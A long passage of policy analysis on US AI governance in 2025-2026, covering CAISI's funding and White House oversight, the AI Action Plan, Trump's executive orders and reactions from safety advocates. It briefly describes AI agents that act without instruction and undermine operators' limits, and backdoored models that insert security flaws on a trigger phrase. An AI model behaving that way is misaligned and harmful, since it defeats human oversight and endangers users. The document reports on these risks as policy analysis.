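The centre's work did change in October, when it, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during model training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices cover AI agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' limits, including safeguards for human oversight. The agencies recommend that developers watch for unexpected activity,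 shut it down, confirm that they have contained it before the agents resume work, and notify the government.

This guidance covers loss of control, the risk that Lutnick's list left out sixteen months earlier. After a summer of loss-of-control incidents, the risk had become "demonstrable". NIST could also present the work as carrying out the AI Action Plan, which had asked the agency to include AI in established practices for responding to incidents.

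### The budget

The centre receives $10 million a year, as it did in 2024. The British institute's budget is £66 million, or somewhat under $90 million. The Associated Press puts that at about eight times the American budget, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer also counts a $10 million loan to CAISI from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the centre's funding to about $15 million in 2026.

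The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the AI-readiness tasks that the Action Plan gave it. CAISI has less than a fifth of that. IFP was campaigning for more CAISI funding, but Britain's spending on a comparable office suggests that the estimate is not excessive.

The shortage seems to affect results. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, and that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and credit CAISI with none. Companies decide what goes into those documents and would leave out anything classified, so CAISI may have found more than the documents show. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million,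 the most that House rules allowed the committee to offer. A larger bill, drafted but not yet introduced, would authorise $100 million.

### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. The two spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. In a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the arrangement.

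Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. People will doubt a favourable report on a product if they suspect that an unfavourable one would never have appeared. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such posts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objected to the secrecy that comes with treating model safety as a national security matter, which in his view overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

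On the other side, unnamed people cited by the Associated Press argue that closeness to the president would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events earlier in 2026 support their argument, since they suggest that the centre gains little from distance if nobody consults it. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and CAISI seems to have tested it days before the models went offline. According to Transformer, those tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Bessent, Sacks and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

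The British institute shows that influence and credibility can go together. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and developers still publish what her colleagues find. But her advisory role is public. Under an informal arrangement, outsiders cannot tell who gave the centre an instruction or whether a report changed after someone at the White House read it.

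The centre may have had little independence left to lose. It is part of NIST, which belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division. White House officials had already removed its director, ordered an announcement off its website and stopped most of its public assessments before anyone asked its staff to report to them. The new arrangement makes such control easier. It could still raise the centre's standing if the centre's findings begin to affect decisions and its reports appear again, but neither had happened by early November.

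The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre some protection by writing its existing duties into statute, so a president could no longer abolish them by memo. It would also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Developers would remain free to ignore the centre's advice, as they have been since 2023.

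## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI. The plan was the administration's first detailed account of what it wanted federal agencies to do about AI. It gave CAISI much more work, naming it in 17 recommendations. It also included the deregulation Vance had promised in Paris, along with measures against some of the dangers he had left out.

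### How the White House drew up the plan

Trump's January order had given three of his advisers 180 days to produce the plan, which was published on 23 July, a day after that period ended. The holders of the same three posts signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting as national security adviser. The White House science office had asked for public comments in February and received more than 10,000. Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser in that office, was the main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*.

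The plan has little legal weight. It is not an executive order, as AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* notes, and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes its goals as nonbinding. To carry out a recommendation, an agency must use its existing powers and money unless Trump signs a further order or Congress acts. Wikipedia counts more than 90 recommendations, while the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103 in its audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

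The AI Action Plan quotes Vance on the first page of its introduction. It uses his argument that onerous regulation "would not only unfairly benefit incumbents" but also paralyse a promising technology, and leaves out his line about hand-wringing. The plan repeats all four points he announced in Paris, including the phrase "gold standard". It says more about danger than he did, stating that the government must keep malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced AI and must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks".

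The AI Action Plan groups its recommendations under three "pillars". The first, on innovation, covers regulation, open models, research, workers, and business and military use of AI. The second covers data centres, the power grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers selling American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from adversaries, testing frontier models and preventing biological attacks. No pillar or heading is devoted to AI safety, and the recommendations that bear on it are spread across all three pillars.

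### Rules and guidance to remove

The AI Action Plan says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is milder than Trump's later charge of trying to paralyse the industry. It recommends that the science office ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and that the budget office work with agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI.

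The AI Action Plan also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide from 2023 that helps organisations identify, measure and respond to the risks of AI systems. The plan does not recommend removing anything on safety, security or unlawful discrimination. Companies could still consider the deleted topics, but the government would no longer encourage them to. The wording can also matter in court. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for instance, offered some legal protection to companies that followed the framework.

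The AI Action Plan also covers the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices and is the closest thing the United States has to a general regulator of AI products. The plan recommends reviewing every FTC investigation begun under Biden to ensure that none rests on a theory of liability (the legal reasoning that makes a company responsible for a harm) that unduly burdens AI innovation. It also recommends that the government seek to change any settlement or court order in a finished case if it has that effect.

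In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside its settlement with Rytr, an AI writing tool. The commission had objected in 2024 that the tool could write detailed customer reviews unrelated to the user's real experience, and Rytr had agreed to stop offering the feature. On the commission's theory, a company could be liable for supplying the means of deception. A broad version of that theory could threaten any general chatbot, because all of them can write a fake review, while a narrower version would cover only products designed or sold for that purpose.

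The AI Action Plan was more cautious about the states. On 1 July 2025, three weeks before its publication, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The plan recommends that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary money for AI, and limit the money if the rules might make it less effective. It also says that Washington should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it does not explain how an official should tell a prudent law from a burdensome one.

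Biden's order had described both the benefits of open-weight models and the danger that users would strip out their safeguards. The AI Action Plan lists only benefits, such as letting small companies and researchers work without depending on a large developer. It leaves the decision to publish a model's weights with the developer and calls for the government to create a supportive environment for open models.

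### Safety work under other names

None of these recommendations would end a test for dangerous capabilities. Elsewhere the authors ask for more such tests, and for research into problems that safety researchers had worked on for years. They acknowledge that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. They therefore recommend a programme on three subjects, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation:

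- **Interpretability** is the attempt to work out from a model's internal calculations how it reaches its answers. An analyst might want to know whether a model identified a missile launcher by its shape or by the snow that happened to surround launchers in its training pictures.
- **Control** means keeping a system within the limits its operators have set. Safety researchers use the word for methods that should work even if the system tries to get round them. The authors write of "AI control systems" without a definition, so they may have had something broader in mind.
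- **Adversarial robustness** is a model's ability to keep working properly when someone feeds it material designed to make it fail.

The AI Action Plan justifies this research on military grounds, because a commander cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, especially where lives are at stake. But the same research is central to the problem of loss of control, because engineers who cannot explain a model's output also cannot be sure what aims it has learned. The plan never mentions that problem, which Biden's order had included in its definition of the models it covered.

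The plan also has a section on evaluations, the tests developers and governments use to judge what a model can do and how reliably. NIST and CAISI are to publish guidelines so that agencies can run their own tests, and CAISI is to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. Other agencies are to pay for testbeds, which are secure settings where researchers can try out a system under realistic conditions. The plan also says that, over time, regulators "should explore the use of evaluations" in applying existing law to AI, a surprising recommendation for a deregulatory document.

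The passage closest to Biden's testing policy comes near the end of the plan. It says the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI is to test frontier models for these risks "in partnership with" their developers, so the tests remain voluntary. In keeping with its theme of competition with China, the plan argues that because American models are ahead, the dangers found in them show what foreign adversaries will probably have before long.

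The plan also recommends that CAISI examine foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a particular signal triggers them. For example, a certain phrase might make a coding assistant insert a security flaw. The plan separately recommends that CAISI test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

The AI Action Plan recommends that teams who respond to computer emergencies also prepare for AI failures. It calls for the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to revise its playbooks, the step-by-step instructions that agencies follow in an emergency, so that security staff consult AI officials. It also calls for the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre through which operators of power grids, hospitals and similar services can share information on threats to AI systems. One such threat is data poisoning, in which an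 attacker plants corrupted examples in a model's training data.

The AI Action Plan called for stricter rules on synthetic DNA than Biden had. Laboratories can order DNA from commercial suppliers by sending them a genetic sequence, and a malicious customer could try to order parts of a dangerous virus this way. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. Biden had told agencies to require, as a condition of research funding, that laboratories buy from suppliers following a federal screening framework. A supplier could show that it followed the framework with an attestation, which is its own statement that it complies.

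The plan keeps the funding condition but calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also calls for a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Without shared data, a buyer turned away by one company can go to another, or split an order among several so that no single piece looks dangerous.

Much of the rest concerns AI security. The plan calls for data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments, help for companies in protecting their models from theft, and location checks on advanced chips to detect smuggling. Of the social harms that Biden had included in safety, it covers deepfakes, mainly as false evidence in court, and job losses, for which it recommends retraining. It does not mention discrimination by software as a danger.

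### Counting "safety", "security" and "risk"

Word counts give a rough measure of how much the language had changed since the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text of Biden's order. The figures below cover running text and headings but exclude footnotes, the table of contents, the opening quotation from Trump, and compounds such as "cybersecurity". The rates adjust for length, since the plan has roughly 9,000 words and the order roughly 20,000.

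| Word | Plan: uses | Plan: per 1,000 words | Biden order: uses | Biden order: per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 0.1 | 25 | 1.3 |
| Security | 40 | 4.4 | about 109 | 5.5 |
| Risk or risks | 16 | 1.8 | about 101 | 5.1 |

Relative to length, "safety" is about eleven times as common in Biden's order as in the plan, and "risk" is nearly three times as common. The rates for "security" are much closer, and the true gap is probably smaller still, because Biden's order repeatedly spells out titles such as "Secretary of Homeland Security", while the plan mostly uses abbreviations. The lengths are estimates, but a 10% error in either would barely change the result for "safety".

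The plan uses the word "safety" only once, in "safety-critical", an engineering term for systems whose failure could kill people. This is unlikely to be an accident, since the plan makes so many recommendations on testing and control. Officials seem to have avoided the word on purpose, or at least to have stopped thinking of this work as safety work. The plan still discusses danger, using "risk" 16 times, including six in the short section on testing frontier models.

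The count is a poor measure of how strict a policy is. Biden's passage on synthetic DNA uses the word "risk" three times, but he settled for attestation. The plan's section on the subject uses neither "risk" nor "safety", but it calls for enforcement. Its section on interpretability and control also uses neither word. Not all of Biden's 25 uses of "safety" concern AI safety. One is in the title of an order on policing, and another is in the name of the organisations that collect reports of medical errors. Biden's document is also an executive order, which needs definitions and formal instructions that repeat the same terms.

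### The three orders of 23 July

According to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*, Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan was released, at an event hosted by the Hill & Valley Forum, a technology policy group, and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Executive Order 14318 replaced Biden's order on data centres. Executive Order 14320 created a programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by late August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, but had not publicly named a package it would support.

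The third order turned one of Vance's complaints in Paris into a condition of selling AI to the government. In Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), Trump called diversity, equity and inclusion one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers build into AI. He cited models that had altered historical facts or shown bias based on race or sex, much like the image generators Vance had mocked.

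Agencies may now buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if it meets two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires the model to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order has exceptions for national security systems and allows for technical limits, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

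The principles can conflict. If a federal employee asks a chatbot whether human activity is warming the climate, a truthful answer will sound partisan to some officials. The word "intentionally" limits the order's reach, because a slant that a model picked up from its training data does not break the rule. It also makes violations hard to prove, which is one reason the order relies on disclosure. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which is critical of the order, explains that vendors must hand over material such as their evaluations and system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Vendors do not have to reveal the model's weights.

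A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its model from the agency's systems. The budget office had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The guidance came out on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. It relies largely on documents that big developers already publish, such as usage policies and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits.

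The order regulates only what the government buys, so companies can still sell the public any chatbot they like. It could still affect those chatbots, because a developer may find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to keep a separate version for the government. The order barely addresses misuse or loss of control, since a model could meet both principles and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

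### The December order against state AI laws

On 11 December Trump also took a harder line on the states than his advisers had in July. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14365, he argued that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies, above all start-ups. He could not cancel those rules himself, because only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can override a valid state law. He therefore used lawsuits, money and existing agencies:

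- The attorney general was to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they regulate business in other states.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to federal broadband money not needed for building networks, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
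- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC was to explain when federal law against deception overrides a state law that makes a model change truthful answers. Trump's example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results.

The last of these is an ambitious legal theory. It describes correcting for unequal treatment as a form of deception. For the theory to succeed, courts would have to accept both that description and the claim that a general law on deceptive trade blocks the state's rule.

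Trump also asked for a draft federal law that would replace conflicting state laws but spare state rules on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and rules on states' own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the proposed law, so they do not limit what the task force may challenge. The only state law he named concerns discrimination, but he also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. These could include safety laws such as the one California passed in September 2025, which requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If a court struck down such a law before a national standard existed, no federal duty would replace it, because Trump had ended Biden's reporting requirement.

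### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

The Wilson Center checked the public evidence for all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It judged that the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. A recommendation could count as completed if the administration had merely issued a document or opened a programme. The Center could not verify the other 33 from public evidence, though some may be under way in secret, particularly those assigned to defence and intelligence agencies.

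The table gives the state of the recommendations that bear on safety, including those that removed rules or guidance.

| Recommendation | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ask which federal rules hinder AI | Done: the science office asked in September 2025 |
| Remove three topics from NIST's risk framework | The Wilson Center's article reports no result |
| Review FTC cases | At least partly done: the commission set aside the Rytr settlement |
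| Limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules | Taken further in Executive Order 14365; the Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026 |
| Buy only ideologically neutral models | Rules in place through Executive Order 14319 and the budget office's guidance |
| DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness | The Wilson Center's article reports no result |
| Testbeds for AI systems | Partly done: the National Science Foundation paid for some, in fields such as farming, transport and disaster response |
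| Test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks | In operation at CAISI, with few published results on American models |
| Standards for high-security data centres | NIST published a first draft on threats and security gaps |
| Centre for sharing information on AI threats | The Wilson Center's article reports no result |
| Include AI in incident response | Partly done: NIST and two security agencies issued voluntary practices in October 2026 |
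| Enforce screening of synthetic DNA orders | The Wilson Center found no new enforcement mechanism |
| Let DNA suppliers share data on suspicious customers | The Wilson Center found no such mechanism |

Of the plan's safety recommendations, model testing has produced the most results. Besides CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the Wilson Center lists a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, which CAISI made jointly with the British institute. All three models are Chinese, which fits the evidence that officials restricted reports on American ones. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

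*One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) says that the plan's attention to national security seemed prescient by its first anniversary, because models had become much better at cyberattacks and at acting on their own. It also says that the White House departed from the plan in how it handled security weaknesses, and that this unsettled the market. Under the plan, CAISI was expected to lead the testing of frontier models, but Trump's June 2026 order gave the leading role to security agencies.

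The Wilson Center concludes that progress was greatest where a department could act by issuing a document, and weaker where it needed construction, money or the agreement of others. This explains much of the table, since an executive order, a request for comments or a draft standard is far easier to produce than a working research programme. It also helps explain why the campaign against state laws moved quickly, since the president could start it by signing a document.

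It does not explain the lack of progress on synthetic DNA. The government already attaches conditions to its research grants, so it could tighten the screening rules without building anything or asking Congress for a new law. In May 2025, two months before the plan, Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace Biden's 2024 framework within 90 days. More than a year later, the Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement with the enforcement the plan called for. The center reports that the 2024 framework still applies to federally funded laboratories, which can comply by buying from a supplier that attests to its own screening.

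## How safety advocates and their critics read the speech and the plan

Most AI safety advocates disliked what they saw in Paris in February 2025, but several praised parts of the AI Action Plan five months later. This doesn't necessarily mean they had changed their minds about Vance, because in February many were complaining about the French hosts and the summit declaration, and some never mentioned his speech. In July they were responding to a plan that gave agencies specific work to do.

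### Complaints about the summit

The most quoted reaction, "missed opportunity", came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. TRT World included it in a report on Vance's speech, so readers could easily take it for a reply to Vance. In the full statement, which Anthropic published, Amodei thanks the French government for its efforts and does not mention Vance.

Amodei thought AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. He agreed with Vance that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian states and guard the supply of chips. But he wanted governments to enforce transparency about the safety plans that more than 16 companies had adopted voluntarily. He also asked them to make it easier to measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous systems, with outside evaluators taking part. These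 requests were much less strict than the licensing that Vance's allies feared.

Amodei was blunter on the podcast Hard Fork. The blogger Manton Reece (2025) quotes him as predicting that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those at the conference were "going to look like fools". Amodei names nobody in the quoted passage.

The researchers' comments were also mostly about the summit. Yoshua Bengio wrote on X that world leaders needed to take the risks "much more seriously", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Stuart Russell, a leading computer science professor, spoke of "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* makes clear that he was talking about the leaked draft of the declaration, days before Vance spoke. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future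 of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, thought countries had not signed the declaration because it was weak, according to a statement quoted in Davies' *'Devoid of any meaning'* (2025).

Some safety advocates, like the White House, opposed signing the declaration. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, told Transformer before the summit that signing would not be in the new administration's interest and that Britain should consider declining too. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, was glad that the American and British governments refused. The refusal to sign is poor evidence of hostility to safety, because these advocates objected that the text left out catastrophic risks, while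 the American delegation reportedly disliked what it said about the environment and the United Nations.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the speech in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, though he thought Washington was right, for the wrong reasons, not to sign the summit statement. In his reading, Vance opposed trying to stop AI from killing everyone and "any precautions whatsoever of any kind". He took the closing story about Lafayette's sword to imply that AI was dangerous only if the wrong people got it first. He noted that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had called the speech brilliant. Sacks was one of the three officials who had to produce the Action Plan, so his approval was a reasonable clue to what might come next.

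### People who welcomed the change

The warmest response came from groups that favour light regulation. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European regulation based on the precautionary principle, under which a developer may have to show that a product is safe before selling it. The institute, a free-market think tank, prefers what it calls permissionless innovation, under which people may try new things without asking first and the law deals with harms as they appear.

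R Street and Mowshowitz largely agree on what Vance meant but disagree on whether it was wise. Their disagreement depends on how much damage AI's mistakes will do. If a bad product does limited damage, a court or a regulator can deal with it afterwards, and waiting for permission only delays the good products. Mowshowitz accepts this for most technologies but thinks error correction may fail with AI, because the first serious mistake could be too large to recover from. R Street did not answer that argument in its response to the speech. It described the earlier summits as pessimistic and argued that if regulation weakened Western companies, authoritarian governments would fill the gap.

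Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the move away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". He cited the renaming of the British institute as evidence that other countries were making the same move, although the institute continued to test models for dangerous capabilities. He was more worried about American states than about Europe. He wrote that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering European-style rules, and that Congress should set a single national strategy instead. He preferred to rely mainly on existing laws.

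Some academics were pleased for another reason, having long thought that talk of human extinction drew attention away from harms that were already happening. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the declaration's shift away from the safety rhetoric of Bletchley Park, though they too called the summit a missed opportunity. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2025), that he was "thrilled" Washington was focusing on opportunity. He thought "responsible AI" a better term than "AI safety". Within weeks, the Commerce Department had removed both terms from its agreement with outside researchers.

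MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, makes this case most carefully. He argues that officials in 2023 adopted the malleable term "AI safety" so they could work on real problems, such as hacking and biological weapons, while placating people who feared extinction. He thinks dropping the term would leave that work intact. He wants the testing to continue and insists that government institutes should also test models for bias. He relays replies from Russell, who told the Financial Times that "You cannot have innovation without safety", and Tegmark, who complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley.

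One weakness of MacCarthy's division between real and speculative risks is that the same tests often serve both. An evaluator who checks whether a model can break into a computer network learns something about what a criminal could do with it and what the model could do if it escaped its operators' control. The ministers in Seoul had treated both as thresholds to watch for. An institute that stopped studying loss of control would save little work and might overlook signs that a model was acting without instructions.

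### Did Vance reject safety or rank it lower?

Near the end of the speech, Vance said his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), a friendly report on a conservative site, quoted this sentence. Mowshowitz, the speech's harshest critic, and R Street, one of its warmest admirers, both quoted Vance at length but left it out. The omission suited both, since each described a clean break with the past.

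Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, took the sentence seriously in *Emergency blog post*, which he wrote at a Paris airport. He inferred that Vance might accept safety rules if they were light, aimed only at the most extreme risks, and free of influence from large technology companies. Vance had dismissed or played down bias, misinformation and job losses, so Brundage reasoned that any remaining safety concerns had to be about extreme risks. He admitted that this required "reading between the lines". He also noted that Vance had at least acknowledged a problem, which in some respects was more than the leaked declaration did.

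The inference is weaker than it looks because Vance did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and a speaker who omits a danger may accept it, doubt it or never have thought about it. He did mention the theft of AI technology and its use by hostile governments. His concession fits those dangers at least as well, and they call for export controls and better-guarded data centres rather than rules on how companies test their models.

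Brundage made a stronger case about security, which he called in some respects "the new safety". He described it as a neglected problem that both parties could support and that needed early investment, because secure chips and data centres take years to build. He thought security might have "more staying power" because safety had acquired a bad name in some circles. He proposed tests of Vance's commitment, such as whether federal contracts would include security requirements and what would happen to Biden's order on data centres, which tied energy to security.

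Going by his wording alone, Vance ranked safety lower, and Mowshowitz goes too far in claiming that he opposed every precaution. But ranking safety lower means something only if it still gets some attention, and Vance named no safety measure he would keep. People who feared the worst were guessing at what he left unsaid more than they were misreading him.

Most of what the administration did afterwards suggests that Vance meant to rank safety lower, not to reject it altogether. In 2025 the government did not close the AI Safety Institute or stop testing models for weapons risks. But the tests stayed voluntary, and no federal reporting duty replaced Biden's, as one would expect if safety work continued where it cost companies little and gave way where it might slow them down. "Reject" is the better word for bias and misinformation, since officials removed them from the institute's work and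 from the guidance they wanted NIST to publish.

### Who benefits from the warnings

Vance had also told his audience to distrust large companies that ask for safety rules. Mowshowitz called this false. He wrote that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had consistently opposed the relevant regulations, and that what he knew of their private positions suggested they were even more hostile. He considered Anthropic's and Elon Musk's support lukewarm at best. Wildeford agreed that big technology companies generally lobbied against regulation, but thought Vance was right about much else, including the need for allies and the dangers of excessive rules.

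The companies' conduct in Paris fits this picture better than it fits Vance's. The day before Vance spoke, Google's Sundar Pichai told the summit, "The biggest risk could be missing out." Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had once asked for a licensing agency, told Axios that people were excited and were thinking that "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe". Influence over policy also doesn't always produce more rules. Transformer and Mowshowitz both argued that the hosts had used the summit to promote the French company Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been France's digital minister. Vance advised asking who benefits, and one beneficiary of a summit where little was said about risk was Mistral, which wanted fewer obligations.

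Brundage, who shared Vance's worry about capture, replied that large companies were not the only ones warning of serious risks. He thought Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts, was well protected from industry influence. Wildeford describes it as a 298-page evidence review supported by some 30 countries, including France. The report describes the pace of AI progress as uncertain but cites emerging evidence that AI could help with hacking and biological attacks. Brundage added that company leaders kept raising the alarm even though they had little to gain from it under this administration.

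Sceptics answer the point about independent scientists with a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists sincerely thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers profited when the legal shops closed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in June 2023, casting worried researchers as the Baptists and large companies as the bootleggers. On this view, Bengio can be entirely sincere, and a rule written in response to his warnings can still protect the companies already in the market. Mowshowitz suspected that Andreessen was behind Vance's argument, though he gave no evidence.

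In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulatory capture. Amodei replied that his company had supported much of the administration's AI policy. He also pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had backed put its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

That threshold is a good answer to the bootlegger argument, because a rule that exempts small companies does little to keep them out of the market. It does not show whether Amodei was exaggerating. A warning that a product may soon be enormously powerful is also a kind of advertisement, so Brundage's point about incentives is weaker than his point about Bengio's report.

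The report cannot settle the question by itself either, because independent scientists such as Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford disagree. Li told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that governments should "lead with science, not science fiction". But the report did give governments a source of evidence on these risks that did not depend on trusting a company.

### Judgements of the Action Plan

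By the spring, some safety researchers were more optimistic. At a meeting in Singapore in late April, experts agreed on a list of research priorities for containing dangers such as loss of control. Tegmark told AFP that "the mood was exactly the opposite of Paris", according to The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025). But this was a meeting of researchers and did not show that any government had changed course.

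The Action Plan did include some measures that safety advocates welcomed. Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, which studies how law can reduce risks from advanced AI, published *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* the day the plan appeared. He put the section on testing frontier models for national security risks first on his list. He also praised the research on interpretability and control, the focus on standards from CAISI, and the preparations for AI emergencies, which he thought would make the country more resilient without directly burdening innovation. He warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

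Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Brandie Nonnecke, was nearly as favourable. Nonnecke argued that engineers' inability to explain their models was a national security risk, and she welcomed the money and attention for the problem. She compared the planned system of evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's approvals. That comparison makes the plan look stricter than it is, because a drug company may not sell a new medicine without approval, while an AI developer could decline CAISI's tests and release its model anyway.

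Those who had criticised the summit or the speech in February were clearly more positive about the plan. Mowshowitz, who had written of "absolute madness" after Paris, titled his post on the plan "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good". Anthropic welcomed the support for CAISI and for new data centres, but still wanted a legal duty of transparency and objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute credited the plan with recognising critical risks, but thought that voluntary promises from companies would not be enough to control them.

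Dean Ball drafted much of the plan, which may partly explain its contents. He opposed a California safety bill in 2024 but supported its milder successor in 2025, after new models impressed him. He favoured measures that would be useful whatever happened, arguing that much of what reduces catastrophic risk also makes ordinary products more reliable. Mowshowitz had quoted Ball in his February post, when Ball was still an outside analyst, as a critic of people who find it inconvenient to believe in powerful AI. Before Ball joined the administration that spring, Mowshowitz was already confident that some people inside it did not share Vance's view.

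The plan's harshest critics in July were mostly people focused on issues other than AI safety. Dozens of labour, consumer and environmental groups called for a "People's AI Action Plan" and objected to letting lobbyists for technology and oil companies write the rules at the expense of workers, families, and clean air and water. The AI Now Institute said that technology billionaires had written the plan for their own benefit.

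The plan's deregulation, its reliance on retraining for workers and its launch at an event co-hosted by Sacks's podcast gave its critics grounds for suspicion. But some of its recommendations went against the wishes of powerful companies. Nvidia opposed location checks on its chips, for instance, and the plan called for exploring them. OpenAI had asked in March for relief from state AI laws, but the plan, released in July, only threatened some of the states' federal money. The sections on regulation and construction can fairly be described as "written for industry", but the phrase fits those on testing and biosecurity poorly.

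Even friendly readers disliked two provisions. Nonnecke feared that officials would use federal money to punish states with stronger protections, and that a vague ban on ideological bias would let officials exclude developers or discourage legitimate safeguards. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments from the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers wrote that he did not envy the civil servants who had to apply the ban, because ideological bias "can be in the eye of the beholder".

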